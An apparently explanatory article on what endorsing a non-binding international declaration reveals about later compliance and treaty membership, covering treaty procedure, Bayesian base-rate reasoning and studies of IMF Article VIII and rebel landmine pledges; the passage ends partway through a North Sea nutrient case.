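# What signing a non-binding technology declaration reveals about later compliance and treaties

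## Non-binding declarations and what can follow them

Ministers from the countries around the Baltic Sea issued declarations on protecting it in 1988 and 1992, and a binding convention on the sea's environment followed in 1992. No such treaty followed the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which governments from both sides of the Cold War agreed on principles for relations in Europe. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which grew out of the accords, is still based on non-binding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) cites both cases.

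A non-binding declaration, which lawyers also call soft law, is a public text that states or companies endorse without taking on a legal obligation. Governments have used non-binding texts for several new technologies. The United States and China announced an understanding on cybersecurity in 2015, a group of spacefaring states concluded the Artemis Accords on space exploration in 2020, and NATO members agreed on principles for artificial intelligence in defence in 2021. When a government endorses such a text, observers may want to know whether it will keep the promise and whether it will later join a binding instrument, meaning a treaty, protocol or law that creates legal obligations.

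### From endorsement to a treaty in force

Endorsement is formal support for a non-binding declaration. It creates no duty under international law, so a government that breaks its commitment owes no reparations for doing so, and other states cannot lawfully take countermeasures in response. Endorsement also does not oblige a government to attend negotiations if others later propose a treaty.

If states go on to negotiate a treaty, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) supplies the default rules. Negotiators first settle the wording by adopting a text. Adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draft it. At an international conference, it instead requires a vote of two-thirds of the states present, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A state that votes for adoption can still stay out of the treaty.

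Signature comes next, and it usually commits a state to less than the word suggests. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signature subject to ratification expresses willingness to continue the treaty-making process. It does carry one legal duty: the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. (Some treaties, mostly routine ones between two states, take full effect on signature alone.)

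Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that never signed can often join through accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

Even then, the treaty's obligations may not yet apply. They begin when the treaty enters into force, which for most multilateral treaties requires a minimum level of participation, typically a fixed number of ratifications. Some treaties also require that states of a certain category be among those ratifying. The Vienna Convention itself took almost eleven years to enter into force, from May 1969 to January 1980. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and may leave only as its own terms or the general law of treaties allow, whereas a government can abandon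 a declaration at any time.

News reports often obscure the differences between these steps by calling every participant a "signatory". A commentary on *Article 36* of the UN Watercourses Convention treats the term as loose and advises against using it for any state that has already consented to a treaty.

Claims that a declaration "worked" are similarly loose, because they can refer to three different outcomes: a state's conduct matches the promise, the state joins a binding instrument on the subject, or it stays in after joining. One outcome can occur without the others. Guzman and Meyer's *International Soft Law* (2010) gives an example. President Carter signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it would not ratify either. Both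 sides nevertheless followed the treaty's limits for several years, each on condition that the other did. An observer who counted only ratifications would record a failure despite this compliance. A state can also ratify a treaty and then break it, or comply for a decade and withdraw.

Good conduct after an endorsement does not show whether the declaration changed what the state did (constraint) or attracted states that would have behaved that way anyway (screening).

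### Why governments choose non-binding form

Governments routinely sign non-binding agreements, which seems odd at first because international law is already weakly enforced and a treaty is the most solemn promise they can make. Guzman and Meyer compare this to two sophisticated companies negotiating an important contract at length, signing it, and adding that no court may enforce it, which companies seldom do with a final deal. They offer four explanations for why governments do this, and do not expect any one to cover every case.

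Some agreements only need to establish a common practice. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, 27 member states inspect ships using harmonised procedures. No member gains much by departing from these procedures, so members would follow them under almost any form of agreement. Officials can conclude a non-binding agreement with less paperwork than a binding one.

For other promises, which a government may later want to break, Guzman and Meyer rely on what they call loss avoidance. A court can order a company that breaches a contract to pay damages, so the other company gains what the first one loses. When a state breaks a treaty, its reputation suffers and other states offer less in return for its future promises, but the injured state does not gain what the violator loses. Retaliation also hurts both sides. A treaty therefore deters more violations than a declaration,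 but the states together lose more when a violation does happen.

Governments drafting a text have to weigh these effects against each other. If everyone would comply with a declaration, the choice between a declaration and a treaty makes no difference. Let *a* be the probability that a treaty would secure compliance and a declaration would not, and *G* the joint gain from compliance in that case. Let *b* be the probability that a party would break either one, and *L* the extra loss if the broken agreement is a treaty. The parties do better with a declaration when *bL* is greater than *aG*. With invented figures, if *a* is 10 per cent and *G* is 50, the treaty's expected benefit is 5. If *b* is 20 per cent and *L* is 30, its expected loss is 6, so a declaration is slightly better.

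If the theory is right, governments will tend to choose a non-binding agreement over a treaty when they expect the treaty to fail often or to improve compliance only a little. Much depends on how reputation works, though, and Guzman and Meyer concede that scholars still dispute whether a state has one reputation or a separate one for each subject, and whether a new government inherits its predecessor's.

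A declaration is also easier to change later, because a state loses less by openly breaking a non-binding rule in the hope that others will accept a new one. Guzman and Meyer expect governments to value this when they are unsure that today's rule will suit tomorrow, they doubt that they could renegotiate it, and one state or a small group could lead the rest to a replacement. They doubt that formal renegotiation is any simpler for soft law, since a text that needed everyone's agreement still needs it for an amendment.

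Guzman and Meyer's example is nuclear trade with India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 45 member states at the time, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and its non-binding guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with the country. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal with India without first consulting the group. Congress changed American law in December 2006, and in September 2008 the group allowed the trade, despite substantial criticism from members. Non-binding rules can be adapted as events change, but this flexibility also lets a powerful state loosen a rule for its own reasons, even one that every member has endorsed. Guzman and Meyer count opportunistic cheating among the drawbacks of non-binding rules.

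The remaining explanation concerns international courts and organisations, whose non-binding rulings influence how states interpret binding rules. It hardly applies to declarations that governments write themselves.

Many scholars give a simpler reason, that governments use declarations to avoid needing parliamentary approval. Guzman and Meyer think this explanation is overstated. Authoritarian governments face no real legislative check, in Westminster systems the executive controls parliament, and an American president can conclude some binding agreements without the Senate. Bradley and colleagues, who interviewed officials in several American agencies, give domestic politics more weight. The usual view is that a president acting alone can make binding agreements on only a narrow range of subjects, while the executive branch claims it can make non-binding ones on practically anything. When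 Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

Officials also gave practical reasons in the interviews for choosing non-binding agreements. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said that the agency prefers them because Congress might cut the money for the work. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission official said that many foreign counterparts have no power to conclude binding agreements at agency level. Sometimes the other side wants a binding agreement. When George W. Bush proposed a non-binding arms reduction agreement to Vladimir Putin, Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to secure the American commitment. These are officials' own accounts, but they suggest that domestic obstacles matter more than Guzman and Meyer allowed, at least for agreements that a legislature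 would fight over. A government facing such obstacles may fully intend to keep a promise that it could not get ratified.

### What the American record contains

Until recently, nobody knew how many non-binding agreements even one government had made. Bradley and colleagues, law professors at Chicago, Yale and Harvard, built two databases to find out. One holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués, mostly from the public archives of the White House and State Department. The other holds more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements, including texts titled "declaration". Only 11 of the 82 agencies and offices they examined kept substantial collections online, so the researchers filed 23 freedom of information requests and sued three departments that were slow to respond.

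The table gives the main subjects, with binding executive agreements (those a president concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote) for comparison.

| Primary subject | Joint statements | Formal non-binding agreements | Binding executive agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, trade and investment | 19% | 24% | 14% |
| Environment, conservation and energy | 11% | 21% | 9% |
| Defence | 28% | 14% | 25% |
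| Science, space and technology | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| Non-proliferation | 7% | 9% | 4% |
| Law enforcement | 2% | 8% | 8% |

Most of the formal agreements are routine. About 57 per cent provide for regulatory cooperation and 53 per cent for exchanging information, and many do both. If one agency stops cooperating, the other can stop too, so neither risks much by doing without court enforcement.

The low figure for defence is almost certainly an undercount. The Department of Defense identified more than 6,000 documents that might fall within the researchers' request, but had handed over only several hundred by the time they finished the study. Some of the apparent growth over time may also reflect the fact that agencies have digitised fewer of their older records. Bradley and colleagues still think the rise is real. Nearly all the officials they interviewed reported heavier use of non-binding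 agreements, as did all but one of the foreign experts and officials they surveyed. The Mexican respondent said that 70 per cent of the agreements now reaching the foreign ministry for review are non-binding.

An American law of 1972 obliges the executive to report binding agreements to Congress, but for fifty years no general rule covered non-binding ones, and agencies often concluded them without telling the State Department. A law that took effect in September 2023 extended reporting and publication to non-binding agreements that are likely to have a "significant impact" on foreign policy or that senior members of the foreign affairs committees specifically request. How many agreements this covers depends on how officials interpret "significant". The State Department's annual digest of significant legal developments included 112 formal non-binding agreements from 1989 to 2019, while the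 database has over 2,300 for the same years. The law also exempts all non-binding agreements concluded under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding between two defence ministries about military AI could go unreported and unpublished.

Bradley and colleagues counted and classified agreements, but they did not measure whether governments kept them or later concluded treaties. They also left out non-binding standards issued by international organisations. Their work shows how common non-binding agreements have become, which is a reason not to read much into a government's use of one.

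### A step, a substitute, or neither

Shelton (2008) observes in *Soft Law* that nearly all recent global human rights conventions followed a non-binding declaration, and that drafting the declaration can build the consensus a treaty needs. Because this observation starts from existing treaties, it does not show what share of declarations led to one, which is the figure needed to estimate whether a new declaration will.

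Shelton also lists cases in which a non-binding text takes the place of a treaty that would be too slow, too costly or politically unacceptable. The emissions pledges in the Paris Agreement on climate change are one example. The agreement as a whole is a treaty, but its drafters wrote that states "should" meet their emissions targets, because "shall" would have created an obligation. The Obama administration insisted on this wording because it did not expect Congress to consent. Other non-binding texts lead to binding rules through national legislation, as when an act of Congress made the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep conflict diamonds out of trade, part of American law. Many joint statements record what leaders agreed at a meeting and lead to nothing further.

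Readers can rarely tell these apart by their wording, which may not even show whether a text is binding now. Of the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong and the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, for example, only the first is a treaty. State Department guidance warns against using "shall" in non-binding agreements, yet the word appears in 31 per cent of those that expressly disclaim legal force. In 2013 the American nuclear regulator concluded a binding arrangement with Vietnam on exchanging safety information and a non-binding one with Australia under an almost identical title. Governments sometimes disagree about whether a text is binding, as when Iran insisted that the 2015 nuclear deal was and the United States held that it was not.

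In 2025, members of the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, were discussing how to set out indicators that separate treaties from non-binding agreements. In June 2026, Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted. The ICLRC, a legal research centre, describes the aim as helping states to distinguish the two kinds of agreement without turning one into the other. Such guidance could settle a text's legal status when governments endorse it, but not whether they will negotiate a treaty afterwards.

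## What an endorsement can tell an observer

To learn from an endorsement, an observer needs to count how many endorsers and how many other states later join a treaty on the same subject. In an invented example, 60 of 190 states endorse a declaration, and a treaty opens for signature some years later. Of the 60 endorsers, 41 join the treaty, as do 27 of the 130 other states.

| | Joined the treaty | Did not join | Total | Joining rate |
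|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the declaration | 41 | 19 | 60 | 68% |
| Did not endorse | 27 | 103 | 130 | 21% |
| All states | 68 | 122 | 190 | 36% |

The bottom row gives the base rate, the share of all relevant states that join, whether or not they endorsed. With no other information about a state, an observer should give it a 36 per cent chance of joining. How far an endorsement should change that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of joiners that had endorsed divided by the share of non-joiners that had. Here 41 of the 68 joiners had endorsed (60 per cent), against 19 of the 122 states that stayed out (16 per cent), so the ratio is about 3.9.

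Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If an observer doesn't know who endorsed, the odds of joining are 68 to 122, or 0.56. An endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3.9, which raises the odds to about 2.2, a probability of 68 per cent. A missing endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.47, because 40 per cent of joiners and 84 per cent of non-joiners had not endorsed. It lowers the odds from 0.56 to 0.26, a probability of 21 per cent.

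So far the formula has only recovered the joining rates in the table, but an observer can also use it to apply past experience to a new treaty with a different base rate. If the new treaty is demanding and only 10 per cent of states are likely to join, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a ratio of 3.9 raises an endorser's chance to about 30 per cent. That is three times the average, but the endorser will still probably stay out. With a base rate of 60 per cent, the same ratio gives 85 per cent. An analyst who expected 68 per cent of endorsers to join because that many did last time would be badly wrong in both cases. Reusing the ratio is also risky, since it assumes that endorsement will separate joiners from the rest as well as it did before. Observers can make the same kind of count with real states for weapons bans and the first AI treaty.

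### Dividing the states into groups

Now suppose that 70 of the 190 states are like-minded on the subject, perhaps because they belong to the same alliances and have voted together for years. Fifty of those 70 endorsed the declaration, as did 10 of the other 120.

| | Endorsers that joined | Non-endorsers that joined |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states (70) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Other states (120) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 11 of 110 (10%) |
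| All states (190) | 41 of 60 (68%) | 27 of 130 (21%) |

The totals are the same as before, but within each group endorsers and non-endorsers join at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Endorsement predicts joining across all 190 states only because most endorsers are like-minded and most other states are not. In this case of pure screening, an observer learns a good deal from a state's endorsement if they don't know which group it belongs to, but nothing more if they already do.

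Endorsement can be useful to a forecaster even if it only identifies states that were already likely to join the treaty, but a campaigner should worry about that possibility. If diplomats persuaded another 60 of the reluctant states to endorse, the same 68 states would still join. Those 68 would include 47 of the 120 endorsers (39 per cent) and 21 of the 70 other states (30 per cent), and the likelihood ratio would fall from 3.9 to about 1.2. The diplomats would have doubled the number of endorsements without gaining a single treaty member, and an endorsement would then be very weak evidence that a state will join.

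If endorsement also constrained states, endorsers would join a later treaty more often than non-endorsers with similar views. But such a gap in real data would not prove that endorsement caused it, because analysts can compare states only on recorded characteristics, such as votes, income or alliances. The gap might instead come from something unrecorded, such as a foreign minister who cares about the subject and would have pushed for the treaty anyway.

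### Unanimous endorsement and missing invitations

If all 190 states endorse a declaration, endorsement is equally common among those that later join a treaty and those that stay out. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and each state's chance of joining remains at the base rate. For the same reason, endorsement of the United Nations norms on cyber conduct, which all members have endorsed, cannot help an observer tell one state from another. That would take other evidence, such as what each state said in the negotiations or did afterwards. A universally endorsed text may still show what wording every state could accept, and an observer can check whether conduct changed after its adoption.

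A state may be absent from a list of endorsers because it was never invited, since some summit hosts invite only certain governments. Suppose that 50 of the 130 non-endorsers in the example were not invited, of which 20 are like-minded states and 30 are others. At the rates given above, 19 of these 50 later join the treaty, or 38 per cent. Of the 80 states that declined to endorse, only 8 join. Among invited states, declining has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2, compared with 0.47 for all non-endorsers, so it is much stronger evidence against joining than absence alone. An analyst who treats all non-endorsers alike will underestimate how likely the uninvited states are to join and overestimate the likelihood for those that declined.

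### Screening against constraint at the IMF

Political scientists have debated screening and constraint most closely in the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Countries that accept Article VIII promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. "Signing" here means accepting the obligation, unlike the preliminary signature that comes before ratification. In 2000, Beth Simmons estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than non-signatories in similar circumstances. She argued that signing increased the damage to a government's reputation if it broke its promise.

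Von Stein (2005) questioned this explanation in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, using the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. In the raw data, signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But the IMF usually pressed countries to remove their restrictions before urging them to sign. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions began to drop about four years before signature, from 70 to 31 per cent. Once von Stein allowed for economic conditions, countries in those four years behaved no differently from countries that had already signed. Even long before signing, future signatories had restricted payments less than countries that never signed.

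Von Stein thought it unlikely that the treaty itself caused the early improvement by leading governments to reform in advance to protect their reputations. Countries were least likely to impose restrictions in the year they signed and became more likely to do so afterwards, which is not how a government trying to build a reputation would be expected to act. The IMF also tended to ask for reforms before signature, which fitted a selection process better.

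To separate the two explanations, she built a statistical model that estimates the decision to sign together with the later decision to restrict, and allows unrecorded influences on the two to be correlated. A government's commitment to liberal economic policy, for example, might lead it both to sign and to leave payments free. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, so the unrecorded influences that made a government more likely to sign also tended to make it less likely to restrict. After this correction, signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points for countries in their first year without restrictions, and had virtually no effect after that. She attributed between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect in the standard model to selection.

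Von Stein concluded that the IMF still mattered, because it persuaded countries to liberalise and discouraged those that had not from signing. Markets could trust a signature because it was hard to get. By analogy, an endorsement of a declaration should tell an observer less if any government can give it without changing anything beforehand.

Simmons (2010) explains in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* that hurdles a government must clear before making a commitment, such as the political effort of winning over a legislature, can separate sincere governments from opportunists. The consequences it would face later for breaking its word can change what it does. A declaration usually skips ratification and so avoids one of the main early hurdles. Endorsing it may still be difficult for a particular government, for instance one whose army objects to the text, and that endorsement would then be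 stronger evidence of sincerity than one from a government facing no such objection.

#### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered von Stein in the same issue of the journal. They agreed that states choose which obligations to accept, and found this unsurprising because nobody would believe promises made at random. But they argued that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that signs in good faith may later face a crisis in which it badly wants to break its promise, and fear for its reputation may then hold it back. They also said that improvement before signature could be an effect of the treaty, whereas von Stein had taken it as evidence of selection.

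Simmons and Hopkins's technical objections were more serious. Von Stein's equation for signing included a variable that marked the years after signature. Every country in those years is a signatory by definition, so the variable predicts signing perfectly, and a model of this type cannot then produce a valid estimate. It gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999. She had also changed several other things, including how the model handled the time since a country's last restriction. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only the correction for selection from her model, the estimated effect rose from 9.8 to 13.7 percentage points in the first year and from 12.9 to 16.4 in the second. On these figures, selection explains about four points, and the other modelling choices explain most of the gap between the two studies.

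They preferred to compare countries that resembled each other before one of them signed. For 66 countries that signed in the fifth year of a six-year period, they looked for partners among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not signed. Few were suitable, since the average estimated chance of signing was 43 per cent for the signatories and 2 per cent for the others. Matching on earlier restrictions and the estimated chance of signing, they found partners for between 42 and 47 of the 66. They also checked that the pairs were similar in openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, as rough measures of the political will to liberalise. In the year after signature, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their partners to restrict payments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points.

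That interval runs from a slight effect to a huge one. Matching also assumes that no unrecorded difference affects both signing and compliance, which von Stein doubted, and it leaves out about a third of the signatories because they had no close match. But her own corrected estimate is no more reliable, because of the fault in her model. Both sides accept that Article VIII screened its members, and there is reasonable evidence that it also constrained them in the first year or two, though the size of that effect remains uncertain.

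Even that modest result may not fully apply to declarations. Simmons and Hopkins think that treaties constrain governments partly because they are law, so a government that breaks one also violates the principle that states must keep their treaties. Breaking a declaration does not violate that principle. The IMF evidence therefore supports the claim that declarations screen governments, at least when endorsing them is burdensome, more strongly than the claim that they constrain governments.

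Researchers have also tried to estimate political will from a state's earlier choices. Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, estimated states' preferences from the treaties they had joined, then used those estimates to correct for selection. An analyst could do something similar for declarations by using a state's past votes and treaty memberships to predict whether it will join a new treaty, then testing whether adding its latest endorsement improves the prediction.

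### Armed groups and landmines

The closest test of a pledge outside treaty law is a study of rebel groups' use of landmines. Armed groups cannot sign the Ottawa Convention, the treaty in which states ban anti-personnel mines. Since 2000 the non-governmental organisation Geneva Call has therefore invited them to endorse a "deed of commitment" with a similar ban, and 50 groups in 10 countries had done so by the end of 2014. In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues examined whether these groups then used fewer mines.

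The study paired each armed group with the government it was fighting and followed the pairs year by year up to 2009. To avoid counting groups that nobody had approached as refusals, the study included only regions where Geneva Call was already active, and repeated the analysis with only the groups Geneva Call had contacted.

A simple comparison showed no difference in mine use between groups that had endorsed the deed and groups that had not. Gleditsch and colleagues then jointly modelled whether the government joined the Ottawa Convention, whether the group endorsed the deed, and whether the group used mines. In this analysis, the deed significantly reduced the groups' mine use. Governments that had joined the Ottawa Convention used fewer mines in the simple comparison, but the treaty's effect was no longer statistically significant once the model accounted for which governments had chosen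 to join.

Selection can thus hide an effect as well as make one appear. Governments that did not use mines were especially likely to join the treaty, which made it look more effective than it was. Geneva Call, by contrast, mainly approached groups that had used mines in the past. If the groups that endorsed were more attached to mines than the others for unrecorded reasons, they could have reduced their use and still looked average. Correcting for selection therefore does not always shrink the estimated effect.

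The result is tentative because it comes from 266 yearly observations and the data on mines also count improvised bombs that fighters set off by remote control. Some individual cases do not fit it. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army had already stopped using mines when it endorsed the deed in 2001, so the endorsement did not cause its good conduct. FARC, the Colombian rebel group, never endorsed the deed despite years of requests, but it began removing mines in 2015 as part of a peace process.

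The deed also differs from most declarations because groups that endorse it agree to let Geneva Call send verification missions. Gleditsch and colleagues suggest that groups may be unusually vulnerable to monitoring, or may value a rare chance of international recognition. A government that endorses a text at a summit already has that recognition and often agrees to no monitoring. The study makes it plausible that a promise without legal force can constrain behavior, especially when somebody checks compliance, but it provides little evidence about unmonitored promises between states.

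One party's pledge may also change what another party does, which a table of endorsers and non-endorsers cannot show. Sudan's government joined the Ottawa Convention two years after its opponents had endorsed the deed. In the theoretical model that Gleditsch and colleagues propose, a government looks worse for staying outside a ban once the rebels have accepted one. Their statistical test of this stage had only eight observations, too few to establish much. Simmons argues that states that never ratify a treaty may still adopt its norms, so comparing members with non-members can understate what the treaty achieved. Comparing endorsers with non-endorsers could understate a declaration's effect in the same way, if the declaration changed expectations for everyone.

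### Why signature and ratification come apart

Signing a treaty resembles endorsing a declaration in that the executive can usually do it without asking the legislature, and the harder decision comes later. Research on treaty signature therefore offers some guidance on how much to expect from an endorsement, although a signature, unlike an endorsement, carries a limited legal duty.

Within three months of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of states that had signed a United Nations convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131. Many of them were slow to ratify it. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, use this example to show that opinion among diplomats in New York can shift before politics at home does. Their study covers 52 global treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and records when each of 193 states signed and ratified them, up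 to 2008.

The states most active in signing were mostly established Western democracies, while new democracies in Eastern Europe led in ratifying. Only Denmark, Norway and Spain ranked high in both. This small overlap suggests that signing is not simply a weaker form of ratifying.

Elsig and Milewicz trace part of the difference to the people who negotiate. Diplomats who help draft a treaty come to see the text as partly their own work, and they build relationships with other delegates who expect them to stand by the compromise, so they encourage their governments to sign. Three of the European Union's negotiators on the Cartagena Protocol, a biosafety treaty, recalled something similar, writing of their "deep satisfaction" at having contributed to the outcome. Such diplomats have much less influence once the treaty reaches a parliament.

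To test this, the two researchers used the size of a state's delegation as a measure of its involvement. Each additional person at a state's mission to the United Nations in New York raised the rate at which it signed treaties by between 0.8 and 1.9 per cent, depending on which other factors the analysis included. For 13 prominent treaties, they also counted the delegates each state sent to the negotiations, and each extra delegate raised the rate of signature by between 1.5 and 5.3 per cent. Neither measure had a consistent effect on how promptly states ratified. Delegation size was linked to ratification in the simplest analysis of the prominent treaties, but not once the researchers added other characteristics, such as how democratic and wealthy a state was.

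Delegation size is a crude measure of participation. It does not show who proposed what, and powerful states tend to have larger missions. The size of a state's New York mission had a correlation of 0.86 with an index of material power. But for delegations to particular negotiations the correlation was only 0.21, and the pattern was the same. This is fairly good evidence that taking part makes officials more willing to sign without making the state quicker to ratify.

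Governments also sign treaties for reasons that have little to do with ratifying them. According to Elsig and Milewicz, the Clinton administration signed the statute of the International Criminal Court partly to keep a say in how the court developed, and the Kyoto Protocol partly to show domestic supporters that it shared their concerns. The United States never ratified either.

This suggests that a state's endorsement of a declaration is weaker evidence that it will ratify a later treaty if its own officials wrote the declaration, because those officials have good reasons to endorse it that their parliaments do not share. The endorsement is still some evidence, since states that care enough to draft a declaration may also have stronger interests in the subject. Elsig and Milewicz also found that more democratic states were quicker both to sign and to ratify, so an observer who knows how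 democratic a state is already knows part of what they could learn from its signature.

### How much the promise requires

So far the outcome has mostly been whether a state joins or behaves well, but good behaviour means little if the promise was easy to keep. In the early 1990s several scholars of international law and politics noted that states generally comply with their treaties and that hardly anyone enforces them. They concluded that enforcement was less important than people had assumed, and that most violations called for help and persuasion. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states generally comply with little enforcement but rejected the conclusions these scholars drew from it.

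They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three-quarters. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals were a waste of money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

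The depth of an agreement is how much a state has to change its behaviour to keep it, compared with having no agreement at all. A government that promises not to buy a weapon it never wanted will have a perfect record of compliance, but it would have behaved the same way without the promise.

Downs and colleagues use a simple trade model to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and consider reducing them. Both gain if both keep the agreement, but each gains more if it cheats while the other complies. As the promised cuts become larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. With the values they chose, a 5 per cent reduction is stable if the injured country retaliates for two periods after a violation. Larger cuts need longer retaliation. Even if one violation ends cooperation for good, the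 countries cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent.

The model's exact numbers depend on its assumptions, but its reasoning applies to declarations. Other states can respond to a broken declaration by criticising the government, withholding favours or abandoning their own restraint. If those responses are weak, then under the model governments will mostly keep shallow promises and break or avoid deep ones. An observer who sees high compliance would then have reason to check what the declaration demanded before crediting it with any effect.

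Measuring depth requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest using conduct at the time of the agreement, or the trend in the years before it, and admit that both are crude. The IMF case shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Just before signature, 31 per cent of future signatories still had restrictions, so by that baseline Article VIII required most of them only to carry on as they were. Four years earlier the figure was 70 per cent, which means the article required a good deal more. The later baseline is better if countries liberalised for their own reasons, but if they did so to qualify, as the IMF wished, it misses most of what the process achieved.

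A shallow promise can still be worth having, for instance if it stops a good situation from getting worse. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with modest agreements in themselves, but they object to using the easy cases as a guide to the hard ones. The same caution applies to forecasts of which governments will join a treaty. A treaty with inspections requires much more of governments than a declaration that asks for "responsible" use of a technology, and some that happily endorsed the declaration will resist the treaty. Both the base rate and the likelihood ratio from an earlier, easier treaty could then be too high.

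### Counting only the declarations that led somewhere

The invented example at the start assumed that a treaty followed the declaration, but many declarations never lead to one. Imagine that governments issue 200 declarations and that 12 treaties follow, 10 of them on subjects that a declaration had already covered. Then 83 per cent of the treaties had a declaration behind them, but only 5 per cent of the declarations led to a treaty. Only the second figure helps predict what will follow the next declaration. Shelton's observation about human rights conventions has the same limit as the 83 per cent figure.

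If 5 per cent of declarations lead to a treaty and 68 per cent of endorsers join when one exists, the chance that a given endorsement ends in treaty membership is about 3.4 per cent (5 per cent of 68 per cent). An analyst who studies only famous declarations that led to treaties will overestimate that chance as 68 per cent.

Research on treaties can have a similar problem when it covers only members. Simmons points out that comparing members with one another can show why some comply better than others, but it cannot show the treaty's effect relative to states outside it. A study of endorsers alone has the same weakness. It might find that nine in ten kept their promise, but it would not show whether nine in ten of the other states had behaved the same way.

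Most of the studies described here include states or groups that stayed out, which avoids that second problem but not the first. Von Stein studied an obligation that already existed, as did Simmons and Hopkins. Gleditsch and colleagues studied a pledge that was open for endorsement, and Elsig and Milewicz began with 52 successfully negotiated treaties. None of these studies can show how often a new declaration leads to anything binding.

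A better sample would include every declaration issued on a subject in a given period, even those that came to nothing. It would record which states had the chance to endorse each declaration and follow them all for the same number of years. The databases that Bradley and colleagues assembled could supply part of this sample for the United States, but not the later outcomes. Elsig and Milewicz treated a state that had not ratified by the end of 2008 as an unfinished observation, since it might still ratify. A state that endorsed a 2023 declaration but has joined no treaty by 2026 is also an unfinished observation, as is the declaration itself if no treaty exists yet.

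## Whether non-binding promises are kept as well as binding ones

Much of the research that compares non-binding and binding promises is about the environment, partly because pollution can be measured. *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007) describes a programme that European and North American governments fund under a 1984 protocol. It collects emission figures, measures air and rain quality, and models how far pollutants travel. The same governments have also often had both a non-binding and a binding rule on the same problem, so researchers can compare the rules without comparing entirely different countries.

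Researchers studying weapons and AI seldom have either advantage. Armed forces conceal much of what they own, and they publish no data on their use of AI comparable to yearly emission figures. Mitchell warns in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that even comparisons between environmental treaties can mislead if they ignore differences in the problems the treaties address. An agreement on an easy problem may look effective whatever its legal form.

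Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, point out that a government cannot sensibly punish a polluting neighbour by polluting more. They therefore expect monitoring and enforcement clauses to matter more in environmental treaties than in treaties where states can retaliate in kind. States can retaliate in kind over weapons, and Washington and Moscow each kept to the limits of an unratified arms treaty on condition that the other did. A non-binding promise about weapons might therefore hold where a similar promise about pollution would fail, provided each side can see what the other is doing.

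Some researchers use "soft" for texts that are not legally binding, and others use it for treaties that are binding but vague, unmonitored or unenforced. A result about soft treaties may therefore not apply to non-binding declarations.

### Halving nutrients in the North Sea

Countries around the North Sea made a promise that really was non-binding. In 1987 their ministers set a target of cutting the nutrients that reached sensitive areas by "in the order of" 50 per cent. Nutrients from farms and sewage feed algae, some of which are toxic, and can leave the water short of oxygen. The commission that ran the 1974 Paris Convention, a treaty on marine pollution from land, repeated the target in its recommendations, but these had no legal force either.

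Norway, where farming was the largest source of nitrogen, adopted the target as national policy and dropped the qualifier "in the order of". The target covered the coast from the Swedish border to Lindesnes, the country's southern tip. In 1989 the government introduced a tax on commercial fertiliser. Officials had agreed on a rate of 50 per cent, or 3 kroner a kilo, but the environmental and agricultural authorities cut it by two-thirds in the final negotiations. Environmental officials and several expert commissions later argued that the tax was too low to affect how much fertiliser farmers bought.

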